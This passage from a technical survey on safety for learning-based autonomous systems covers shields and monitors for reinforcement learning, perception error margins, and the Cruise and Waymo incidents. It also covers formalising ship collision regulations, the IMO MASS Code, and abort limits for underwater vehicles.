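The advantage of a penalty is that the controller itself learns to avoid danger. Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of a snake that had an incentive to take risks. All four lost 100 points for losing a game, and two also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

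| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

The snakes that had trained with a shield did worse when it was removed, probably because they had rarely or never experienced a collision. Penalizing blocked actions only partly reduced the difference. With the shield on, all four versions performed about equally well and never lost by colliding. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

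These results suggest that a controller that learns in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, can train with penalties and have a shield added afterwards. A robot that learns in the real world needs the shield from the start. A shield can also be too cautious. Another snake trained with the strict shield scored slightly worse than one with a permissive shield, because the strict shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, and its opponent finished first.

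### When the model is wrong

The proof for the water tank assumes that at most 2 litres flow in per second. If a new pump delivers 3, the shield still lets the controller open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have received 9 litres and overflowed. In the method that Alshiekh and colleagues use, if the shield observes something that its model rules out, such as this faster inflow, it treats the game as won and no longer blocks any action. Engineers can add a fallback, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests braking or landing if the machine leaves the winning region.

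A model that allows for more possibilities is less likely to be wrong, but it makes the shield more restrictive and can leave it with no safe actions. Even a correct model doesn't help if the vision system misses the object ahead.

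## Recognising the features from sensor data

A rule about the distance to an obstacle does not work if the measured distance is wrong. Much of the research on shields avoids this problem by reading exact positions from the simulator's internal state, but a car on the road has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors. In 2020, Hunt and colleagues presented Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), a first attempt to enforce formal safety constraints on controllers that learn directly from images.

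### From images to positions

VSRL starts by training an object detector to find the objects that matter for safety. The researchers supply one picture of each such object and one of the background. Software pastes the objects onto the background in random places, sometimes rotated or flipped, to make as many labelled training images as needed. For each point in an image, the trained detector estimates the probability that an object of a given type is centred there. It reports an object wherever this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring point has a higher one.

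The controller learns from the whole image, while a monitor checks each proposed action against the detected positions. Hunt and colleagues derive the monitor from a model they proved safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. If the monitor rejects an action, the software picks a safe one at random. They prefer this to a fixed substitute, which would give the unsafe action the same effect as the safe one, so the controller would not learn to avoid the unsafe action.

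The guarantees depend on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and the researchers know the maximum number of objects.
2. The system starts in a safe state, and as long as it takes only safe actions, it always has another safe action available.
3. The model of the surroundings includes everything that can really happen to the safety-relevant objects.
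4. A simplified model of the controller also includes everything the controller can really do. It might require braking near a hazard, for example, and allow any action elsewhere.

The first theorem is that if these assumptions hold throughout a run, every state in it is safe, even while the controller is still learning. The proof uses a condition that implies safety, holds at the start, and remains true after every permitted action and the movement that follows. By induction, the condition holds at every step.

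The second theorem is that if the learning algorithm would find the highest-reward policy without the monitor, then with the monitor it finds the highest-reward safe policy. To prove this, Hunt and colleagues treat the monitor as part of the environment. A safe policy never triggers the monitor, so it earns the same reward as before, while an unsafe policy behaves like some safe policy once the monitor has replaced its unsafe actions. The best policy in the monitored environment is therefore the best safe one. Learning with neural networks often doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because it stops at a policy that isn't the best.

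Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in four simple simulated environments:

- In XO, the controller collects X symbols and avoids O symbols.
- In cruise control, a follower has to stay close to a leader without hitting it.
- In goal finding, the controller has to reach a goal, and touching an obstacle ends the run.
- In "pointmesses", the controller earns reward for cleaning up messes on the way to a goal. Hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, so the controller can earn more by crashing and then cleaning up.

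The table shows medians over at least four training runs.

| Environment | PPO reward | VSRL reward | PPO unsafe actions | VSRL unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

VSRL avoided every unsafe action and lost almost no reward, although neither method learned the last two tasks well. In XO, the detector located the O symbols but not the X symbols, so the controller had to learn to find the X symbols from the image. This supports the claim that people need to name only the features that affect safety.

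The results are much weaker evidence about perception. The environments were simple drawings with objects of constant size, and the detector was trained on pictures of the same objects. Real pedestrians vary in size, clothing and posture, so the first assumption is much harder to satisfy on a street. Hunt and colleagues call all four assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but that seems too optimistic for the first.

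### How much room an error needs

Hunt and colleagues illustrate the monitor with a point moving along a line towards a stationary obstacle, which could represent a car approaching a wall. The signs in their printed formula are inconsistent, but the condition is easy to derive. Suppose the car is a measured distance d from the wall and travelling at speed v, and the controller proposes an acceleration a. The controller can't change its decision for up to T seconds, after which the car can brake at a rate B.

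During the T seconds, the car travels vT + ½aT² and reaches a speed of v + aT. Braking to a stop takes another (v + aT)²/2B. The true distance could be as little as d − ε, so the action is safe if

d − ε > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2B

Multiplying by 2B and collecting terms gives the monitor's condition:

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and chooses an action every half second. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 m/s before its next decision. It then needs 12.1 metres to stop. With an error ε of 1 metre, the monitor allows this acceleration only if the measured distance is more than 18.35 metres. The next table shows the distance each action requires for different errors.

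| Proposed action | ε = 0 | ε = 1 m | ε = 3 m | ε = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 17.35 m | 18.35 m | 20.35 m | 22.35 m |
| Keep the same speed | 15 m | 16 m | 18 m | 20 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 10 m | 11 m | 13 m | 15 m |

Each extra metre of possible error adds a metre to the required distance, whatever the speed. At 10 m/s this is acceptable, but a car with an ε of 5 metres would always have to keep a measured distance of at least 5 metres from a wall, which would make parking difficult.

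Setting ε too low is dangerous. Suppose engineers assume an error of 1 metre, but the detector reports that a wall is 18.5 metres away when the true distance is 15.5. The monitor then lets the car accelerate. Even if the car brakes fully half a second later, it hits the wall at about 15 km/h.

The error in a distance can also be larger than the error in a position. If the software estimates the positions of both the car and the obstacle from the image, and each estimate can be off by half a metre, the distance between them can be off by a full metre. This is probably why Hunt and colleagues assume a perception error of ε/2 in this example but keep a margin of ε.

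### Missed, misclassified and hidden objects

A margin doesn't help when the detector misses an object, such as a pedestrian to whom it assigns a probability of 0.49, just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more pedestrians but also causes more false detections, so the car brakes for shadows and posters.

The detector can also locate an object correctly but label it wrongly. Manas and colleagues mention attacks in which someone alters an image slightly so that a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and the software then applies the wrong rule. One defence they describe adds written knowledge about the shapes and colours of signs to the network's training. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, networks trained this way resisted such attacks significantly better than ordinary networks and performed about as well on normal images. High-level features can therefore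 help with recognition as well as with the rules.

Even a perfect detector can't detect a person hidden behind a parked vehicle. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car was going 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before hitting the child, who suffered minor injuries. With the braking and decision time assumed above, a car at that speed needs about 9.6 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time if someone appears closer than that.

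The car could still have had reason to slow down earlier, because it was school drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. People have words for all of these, so they could write a rule that lowers the speed limit when several of them are present. Manas and colleagues describe software that makes a related inference, using a graph of the scene to predict which objects the sensors have missed. On real driving data, its top prediction was correct 87% of the time. But applying a rule about distance would also require the missing object's location.

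### Shields that allow for several possibilities

A shield can account for hidden objects by keeping track of every situation the car might be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combines such shields with deep reinforcement learning. The software starts with the set of all possible initial states. After each action and observation, it computes which states could follow and removes those that would not have produced that observation. The shield allows an action only if safety remains achievable whichever state in the set is the true one.

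Suppose a car approaches a parked van and the model contains two states, one with a child behind the van and one without. Both produce the same camera image, so the software keeps both in its set of possible states. Accelerating is safe only if there is no child, so the shield blocks acceleration. Once the camera shows that nobody is behind the van, the software removes the state with the child and the car may accelerate.

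The shield can be computed without knowing how likely it is that a child is present. Carr and colleagues use an earlier theorem that only the set of possible states matters, because an action with any chance of causing a violation breaks a rule that must always hold. If the rule only forbids bad states, the model must include every event that can happen, but it may also include events that never do. If the specification also requires the controller to reach a goal eventually, the model must include exactly the events that can happen.

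Errors in modelling the observations are a more serious difficulty. The guarantees allow for errors in the probabilities of events, but they assume that the model correctly describes what the sensors can report in each state. Suppose the detector occasionally misses a child in plain view. If the model omits this possibility, the software wrongly rules out the state with the child after one image with no detection. If the model includes it, no number of such images rules out that state, because the detector could have missed the child every time. The car would then have to creep past every van. Probabilities would help, because ten images in a row with no detection make a child much less likely, but the shield could then only limit the risk.

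Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six small problems, such as evading an opponent or avoiding obstacles. Only the shielded controllers explored safely. Unshielded controllers still made unsafe choices when they received the set of possible states as extra information, and some unshielded controllers remained unsafe even after training.

The researchers also found that they could gradually withdraw the shield after training without losing its performance benefits. Carr and colleagues recommend withdrawing it when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate rather than dangerous, so their advice may not conflict with that of Könighofer and colleagues, who recommend leaving the shield on. A controller that suddenly loses its shield has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions.

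### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a detector a measured probability of error. The software outputs a set of labels instead of just one, and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

To calibrate it, engineers could take 99 labelled images that the network has not trained on. They score each image by subtracting the probability the network gave to the correct label from 1, so a high score means a bad prediction. They use the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.85, the set for a new object contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives 55% to "pedestrian", 30% to "cyclist" and 10% to "road sign", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the monitor can apply whichever rule is stricter.

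If the new objects come from the same kinds of scenes as the calibration images, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. The same method can set ε for a distance rule. Engineers measure 99 distance errors and use the 90th smallest as ε. A new error will then be no larger than ε at least 90% of the time.

Large prediction sets make a car very cautious. In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues describe a method that shrinks the sets by checking several predictions against each other, using a graph of which combinations make sense. The graph could, for example, rule out a traffic light that is crossing the road. On two driving datasets, the method made the sets up to 80% smaller and up to 30% more consistent while keeping the guaranteed coverage.

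These guarantees are weaker than the bound that Hunt and colleagues assume. The sets could contain the correct label 99% of the time on average, but much less often for pedestrians at night. If a scene contains 20 objects and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one set leaves out the correct label. The guarantee also fails if the roads differ from the calibration images, and an object that the detector misses gets no set. Prediction sets are therefore most useful for objects that the car has detected but can't identify with confidence.

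### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The software had a reasonable policy for what to do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here the car was meant to stay where it was, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

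The engineering firm Exponent investigated why the car kept going after hitting a pedestrian, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software estimated the pedestrian's position inaccurately, so it misidentified where the car had hit her. Whether it recognised her as a pedestrian made no difference at this point, because it treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing its response. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software made the car continue.

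The main fault was therefore in the recognised features. The rule depended on whether the impact was frontal or from the side, and a modest error in position can change which one it is, so adding a margin to a distance would not have fixed the fault. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, adds that the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible in a side camera, and the software briefly detected them but didn't track them.

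Remote staff could not have stopped the car from moving off, because it did so about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and they connected only when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move, since it had just lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit. This criticism also applies to the rule, which let the car act on one uncertain classification when waiting would have been safer. The car finally stopped because of a difference between its wheel speeds, caused by the pedestrian's body resisting the movement. Without that difference, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

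Koopman also reports that before the impact, the car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He considers this inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down, or do whatever else is needed to protect them. The software then predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car that could have led to a collision between them. But it only checked whether either path conflicted with the car's own, so "two other road users are about to collide" was not a feature it used.

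Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman points out that the car could have avoided it by starting to brake when the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It started braking 0.25 seconds before. Cruise changed the collision software in response to the crash and stated that, with the update, the car would have stayed still after hitting her.

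### Waymo and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped beside such a bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove around it, close to the children getting off.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a series of these incidents resulted from an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. After the release, some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus wrongly classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

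The cars had detected the bus and responded to it, but their software wrongly inferred the feature "I am blocking a priority vehicle". It also wrongly ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. If staying stopped had ranked higher, the false inference would have done no harm. Waymo's repair fits this explanation, since it removed that ranking. The company doesn't explain whether engineers wrote the old ranking or the software learned it. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to this behaviour and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

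An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) recounts that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but on these preliminary facts the immediate error was the agent's, since the car had stopped correctly and moved on because of that one answer. Waymo could have required a second check before letting a car pass a possible school bus, though cars would then have waited longer when there was no need to stop.

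Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the 2025 repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but police don't necessarily cite every violation. NHTSA has not yet established how many of the later incidents were caused by the rules, the recognised features or the remote staff.

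## Ships and the collision regulations

Ships' officers have 38 written rules for avoiding collisions, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). No other collision-avoidance rules apply in international waters, and the open sea has no lanes or junctions to describe. The COLREGs should therefore be easier to turn into formulas than a traffic code, but they leave most numbers to the officer's judgement and describe encounters between only two vessels.

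### Who gives way

When two power-driven vessels in sight of each other risk colliding, their duties depend on how they meet.

| Encounter | How the vessels meet | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on (Rule 14) | On opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) |
| Crossing (Rule 15) | On crossing courses | The vessel with the other on its starboard side gives way |
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One comes up on the other from behind | The faster vessel gives way, on either side |

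The give-way vessel must change course early and clearly enough for the other vessel to notice. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the other vessel is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed. If the give-way vessel doesn't do enough to avoid a collision, Rule 17(b) requires the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre as well. Rule 2(b) allows any vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

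Under Rule 13, a vessel is overtaking when it comes up on another from more than 112.5 degrees off the other's bow. But the COLREGs give no angle at which a head-on encounter becomes a crossing, although the two carry different duties. Rule 6 requires a "safe speed" that depends on visibility, traffic and equipment, but gives no figure. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that the COLREGs were designed for human involvement and that many provisions are ambiguous. It also cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor, so human officers don't apply them reliably either.

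### The closest point of approach

A program first has to decide whether two vessels risk colliding. A common method is to calculate their closest point of approach (CPA), where they would be nearest if both kept their course and speed. Let r be the other vessel's position relative to one's own, and w its relative velocity. After t seconds, the relative position is r + wt. The time and distance of the closest approach are

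t_CPA = −(r · w) / (w · w)

d_CPA = |r + w t_CPA|

The dot means multiplying the two eastward components together, doing the same with the two northward components, and adding the results. A negative time means the vessels are already moving apart. If w is zero, the distance between them never changes.

Suppose a ship is travelling north at 6 metres per second (about 12 knots). Another ship, 2,000 metres further east and 2,200 metres further north, is travelling west at the same speed. Then r is (2000, 2200) and w is (−6, 0) − (0, 6) = (−6, −6), which gives

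t_CPA = (12,000 + 13,200) / 72 = 350 seconds

The relative position at that time is (−100, 100), so d_CPA is 141 metres. For container ships 175 metres long, this is a collision or very close to one.

The other ship is 42 degrees off the starboard bow and heading across from right to left, so this is a crossing and the northbound ship must give way. If it immediately turns 20 degrees to starboard, the closest distance grows to 655 metres and it passes behind the other ship. If it turned 20 degrees to port, the closest distance would be only 376 metres and it would cross the other ship's bow.

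Someone still has to decide which distances are too small and how early a ship must act. In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021), Krasowski and Althoff tried to avoid a distance threshold by using velocity obstacles. This method draws a circle around each ship and finds the velocities that would make the circles touch. For two ships on steady courses, this is equivalent to checking whether d_CPA is smaller than the two radii combined, so someone must choose the radii instead of a distance. In 2024, they tripled the radius for the other ship so that the program would also flag ships passing too close.

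### Putting numbers into the rules

As far as Krasowski and Althoff knew, their paper was the first to express the COLREGs in temporal logic. They assumed open sea, good visibility and power-driven vessels. Their six rules are as follows.

| Rule | COLREGs | What a vessel must do |
|---|---|---|
| R1, safe distance | 4, 8(d) | Avoid any course and speed that could cause a collision within 300 seconds |
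| R2, safe speed | 4, 6 | Travel forwards at no more than 20 m/s |
| R3, crossing | 11, 15, 16 | As give-way vessel, turn at least 20 degrees to starboard |
| R4, head-on | 11, 14, 16 | Turn at least 20 degrees to starboard |
| R5, overtaking | 11, 13, 16 | As give-way vessel, turn at least 20 degrees to either side |
| R6, stand-on | 11, 15, 17 | Change course by less than 10 degrees |

The researchers chose these numbers from the COLREGs and expert knowledge. The speed limit is a typical engine limit, so R2 is almost impossible to break and captures little of what an officer means by a safe speed.

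The predicate "crossing" combines three conditions. The ships could collide within 420 seconds, the other ship is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard, and it is heading towards the left. With shortened names, R3 is:

G ( ( ¬crossing ∧ G[10 s, 60 s] crossing ) ⇒ ( F[0, 120 s] starboard-turn ∧ F[60 s, 180 s] ¬crossing ) )

If a crossing begins and lasts a minute, the ship must make its turn within two minutes, and the encounter must end within three. In the worked example, the ships are 2,973 metres apart with a relative speed of 8.5 metres per second. That leaves about 350 seconds, so R3 applies. Two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots would have to act when about 4,500 metres apart. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that this may be too cautious near the shore.

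The comparison with the 420 seconds is reversed in the 2021 paper's formula, although the accompanying text is correct. As written, the formula would flag distant collisions and miss imminent ones. The comparison is correct in the researchers' 2024 paper.

The definitions also leave a gap between head-on and crossing encounters. A head-on encounter requires the other ship to be within 5 degrees of the bow and its heading to be within 5 degrees of opposite. Suppose two ships travelling at the same speed are on a collision course, each 4 degrees off the other's bow. Their headings are 8 degrees from opposite, so the encounter isn't head-on. It isn't a crossing either, because each ship is less than 5 degrees off the other's bow. R1 records a violation, but neither ship has a duty to turn. Using 10 degrees instead of 5 would fix this case but create the same gap for ships between 5 and 10 degrees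 off the bow.

Krasowski and Althoff tested the rules on about 1,300 vessels in three areas off the US coast, using positions that ships broadcast by radio in January 2019. Compliance with each rule was between 98% and 100%, and 98% of vessels obeyed all six. On German motorways, only 36.6% of vehicles had obeyed all the traffic rules tested.

The high figure is partly due to ships having more room than cars, and partly to how rarely the rules applied. When the researchers later searched the same month's data for critical encounters, they found only 49. Most of the vessels had probably never needed to give way, so they counted as complying with the give-way rules.

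### Learning with only legal manoeuvres

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) used these formulas to restrict a controller while it learned. They replaced R1 with an emergency rule for cases where the other ship fails to act. The emergency rule ranks highest, then the three give-way rules, then the stand-on duty.

A statechart, a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them, tracks which rule is in force. It has one mode without duties, one for each of the three give-way encounters, one for standing on and one for emergencies. Krasowski and Althoff prove that two ships can never be in more than one kind of encounter at once, so the give-way and stand-on duties never conflict. They don't prove that every collision course belongs to one of these encounters, and the gap near the bow remains in the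 2024 definitions. A ship on a collision course in that gap has no duty until the emergency rule applies.

The controller normally chooses from seven accelerations and seven turning rates. The program removes, or "masks", every choice that would break the rule in force:

- A stand-on ship has only one choice, which is to keep its course and speed.
- A give-way ship must begin with a turn of at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. For each such turn, the program searches for a way to continue, by turning further, holding speed or accelerating, that clears the other ship within 200 seconds. If it finds none, it masks the turn.
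- In an emergency, a separate program takes over the steering.

The program checks a give-way manoeuvre on the assumption that the other ship will keep its course and speed, as the COLREGs require of a stand-on vessel. It detects emergencies with a set-based prediction, which covers every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes. At the assumed maximum acceleration of 0.045 m/s², a ship can move about 730 metres sideways from its expected position in that time. If the controlled ship would enter this set by holding its course, the emergency program steers it behind the other ship's stern. The controlled ship first turns 90 degrees if the other ship is coming almost straight at it. If speeding up is enough to get clear of a ship behind, it does only that.

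The proof shows that the ship complies with the formulas, but not that it avoids collisions. The COLREGs don't define what it means to minimise risk in an emergency, so Krasowski and Althoff couldn't specify or verify it. Engineers also have to tune the numbers by hand, for example so that the ship detects an encounter early enough to finish giving way before an emergency begins.

### Putting the COLREGs into the reward

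Most earlier learning systems for ships put the COLREGs into the reward. Krasowski and Althoff cite several, including risk-based work by Heiberg and colleagues. For comparison, Krasowski and Althoff trained one controller with a penalty for collisions only and another with an additional COLREGs penalty taken from an earlier system. This penalty depends on the other ship's distance, bearing and speed, and has four adjustable parameters. As printed, it uses the size of the bearing angle but not its sign, so any difference between port and starboard has to come from the parameters, and an officer would struggle to recognize the crossing rule in the formula.

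The researchers generated 2,000 critical two-ship encounters and held back 30% for testing. The controlled ship was a 175-metre container ship, and the other held a nearly constant course and speed. They trained ten controllers of each type for three million steps. The first table shows the average results in the generated test encounters. "Mask" means the program blocked non-compliant choices during testing.

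| Training | Mask in testing | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | no | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| COLREGs penalty | no | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Collision penalty only | yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| COLREGs penalty | yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Mask and COLREGs penalty | yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The COLREGs penalty reduced violations by only about 15%. A penalty with better parameters might reduce them further, but the method gives a designer no way to judge when the penalty is good enough. The zero violations with the mask follow from the design, since the mask and the test use the same formulas. The zero collisions are stronger evidence, although the other ship in these tests never did anything unexpected.

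Adding the mask after training roughly halved the share of runs in which the ship reached its goal. Adding a shield after training caused no such problem for the snakes in Könighofer and colleagues' game. Krasowski and Althoff think the mask led the ships into situations that were rare or absent in training. Controllers whose rules often require long manoeuvres may therefore do better if they are trained with the restriction from the start.

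They then placed the controlled ship in the 49 recorded encounters.

| Training | Mask in testing | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | no | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| COLREGs penalty | no | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Collision penalty only | yes | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
| COLREGs penalty | yes | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Mask and COLREGs penalty | yes | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

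These encounters were easier, and adding the mask late reduced performance only slightly. A collision rate of 0.41% is two collisions in 490 runs, too few to show that the mask made real traffic safer. The COLREGs penalty didn't reduce violations here.

More recent work addresses the choice of training encounters and measurement error. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) searches for situations in which the controller breaks one of the three give-way rules and uses them to train it. The 2024 system assumed exact measurements of the other ship's position and speed. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the set of positions and headings the other vessel could have, and the smallest and largest robustness over that set. The encounter rule applies throughout the set if both values are positive, and the result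 is inconclusive if one is negative and the other positive. In tests that included physical model vessels in waves, this method detected risk better than ordinary signal temporal logic and a commonly used risk measure.

### Encounters between several vessels

A ship must hold its course when another ship is overtaking it and turn when another is crossing from its starboard side. If both happen at once, the COLREGs put avoiding a collision first but don't specify which duty takes precedence. Krasowski and Althoff limited their 2024 system to two ships for this reason, and argue that regulators need to fill the gap.

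*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) ranks each vessel's priorities in a partial order, like those in rulebooks. Avoiding collisions ranks first, and the give-way and stand-on duties rank below it, with no order between them. Each vessel's own aims, such as a short route, come last. Each vessel has a list of possible trajectories, and the software looks for equilibria, which are combinations of trajectories where no vessel could do better by its own ranking by changing only its own trajectory. It then picks an equilibrium with the lowest total collision severity and the best overall compliance with the other duties.

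The researchers tested seven simulated encounters of two to four vessels. In one, three ships approach each other in a triangle, so that each must give way to one ship and stand on for another. All three turn to starboard and break their stand-on duties. Across the seven encounters there were no collisions and 13 violations, ten of stand-on duties and three of give-way duties.

Lercher and colleagues certify all 13 violations as "forced", meaning that the vessel could obey the rule only by doing worse on a duty that isn't ranked lower. Since the two kinds of duty are unranked, a vessel can break either one to serve the other and pass the audit. The audit also changes only one vessel's trajectory at a time, so it can miss a better solution that requires two vessels to change together. A "forced" violation is therefore excusable under the law's priorities, but someone might still have been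 able to prevent it.

The method can also identify a vessel that ignores the rules. In four tests, one vessel headed straight for its goal at full speed. The audit flagged that vessel in three of them. In the fourth, it was supposed to stand on for both other vessels, so its straight course was legal.

Regulators could settle more conflicts by adding priorities. Rule 18 already ranks types of vessel, such as by requiring a power-driven vessel to keep clear of one that is fishing. When the researchers extended this ranking to conflicts between several vessels, the number of legal equilibria in a triangle with one fishing vessel fell from 92 to 50. The change removed the 42 equilibria in which a power-driven vessel failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

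In these tests, every vessel committed to a complete trajectory before the encounter began. The two methods that don't require vessels to know each other's private aims rely on exchanging proposed trajectories, which a ship with a human crew may be unable to do. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), each vessel instead predicts what the others will do. The paper reports no collisions or rule violations in ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels, and shows four vessels meeting at a canal intersection without communicating. The twenty two-vessel encounters are encouraging but can't show how the method resolves conflicting duties.

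### The MASS Code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, the MASS Code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code covers cargo ships, took effect on 1 July 2026 and isn't mandatory. The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when ashore.

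The full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). An autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs, and its navigation system should have a means of acting in accordance with them to prevent collisions. The Code adds three expectations:

- Decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits.
- Any avoiding action should be based on an assessment of the risk and of what is necessary to avoid it.
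- The action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

People must also be able to override the navigation system immediately, by simple means that are independent of it.

These collision-avoidance provisions contain no angles, distances or times. "Timely" leaves open whether a ship should act at 420 seconds or 200, and developers have to decide where a head-on encounter ends. The third expectation would rule out turning away from one ship into the path of another, but it doesn't specify which duty a ship may break when it can't fulfil both. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review from November, lists interpreting and formalising the COLREGs as a continuing challenge.

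IMO plans a trial period to gather experience with the Code before developing a mandatory version in 2028. It expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

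## Submarines and drones: limits on depth, altitude, area and energy

A ship's duties under the COLREGs depend on what other ships are doing, but underwater vehicles and drones often work alone. Many of their written safety rules set limits on a few quantities: depth or altitude, height above the seabed or ground, distance from a boundary, energy left for the return trip, and time since the last contact with an operator. Each rule compares one measurement with one number. Developers seem to favour such checks. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), checking variables against set ranges was the most common way of monitoring autonomous systems in operation, at 29%, though only 34 people answered that question.

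These limits are hard to set because the right value for one often depends on another quantity. A battery level that is more than enough near home may be far too low for a drone that has drifted downwind.

### Depth limits and abort rules

The Slocum glider is an underwater research vehicle that moves by slowly sinking and rising. Its operators write each mission as a text file that includes the conditions for aborting the mission. With a sample file in Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012), the glider aborts if its battery falls below 10 volts or if nothing has reset a watchdog timer for 48,600 seconds (13.5 hours). According to a comment beside the voltage, operators should lower it to 9 for lithium batteries.

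*Morpheus* (2022) describes a small underwater vehicle. Before launch, operators set its maximum depth, minimum battery voltage, maximum motor current, maximum internal pressure and mission end time. They can also set a shallower depth limit for a particular region. If the vehicle breaks a limit, it switches to a safe mode chosen for that limit. The limits apply whichever program is steering.

Some abort rules must depend on past events as well as current readings. *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) describes a vehicle that continuously checks for leaks and excessive depth, and drops a weight and surfaces if it detects either. A leak may stop as the vehicle rises and the water pressure falls. If the rule used only current readings, the vehicle would then resume its mission and dive again. The software therefore sets a "mission aborted" flag that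 stays true after the leak stops. In temporal logic, this is G (leak ⇒ G abort).

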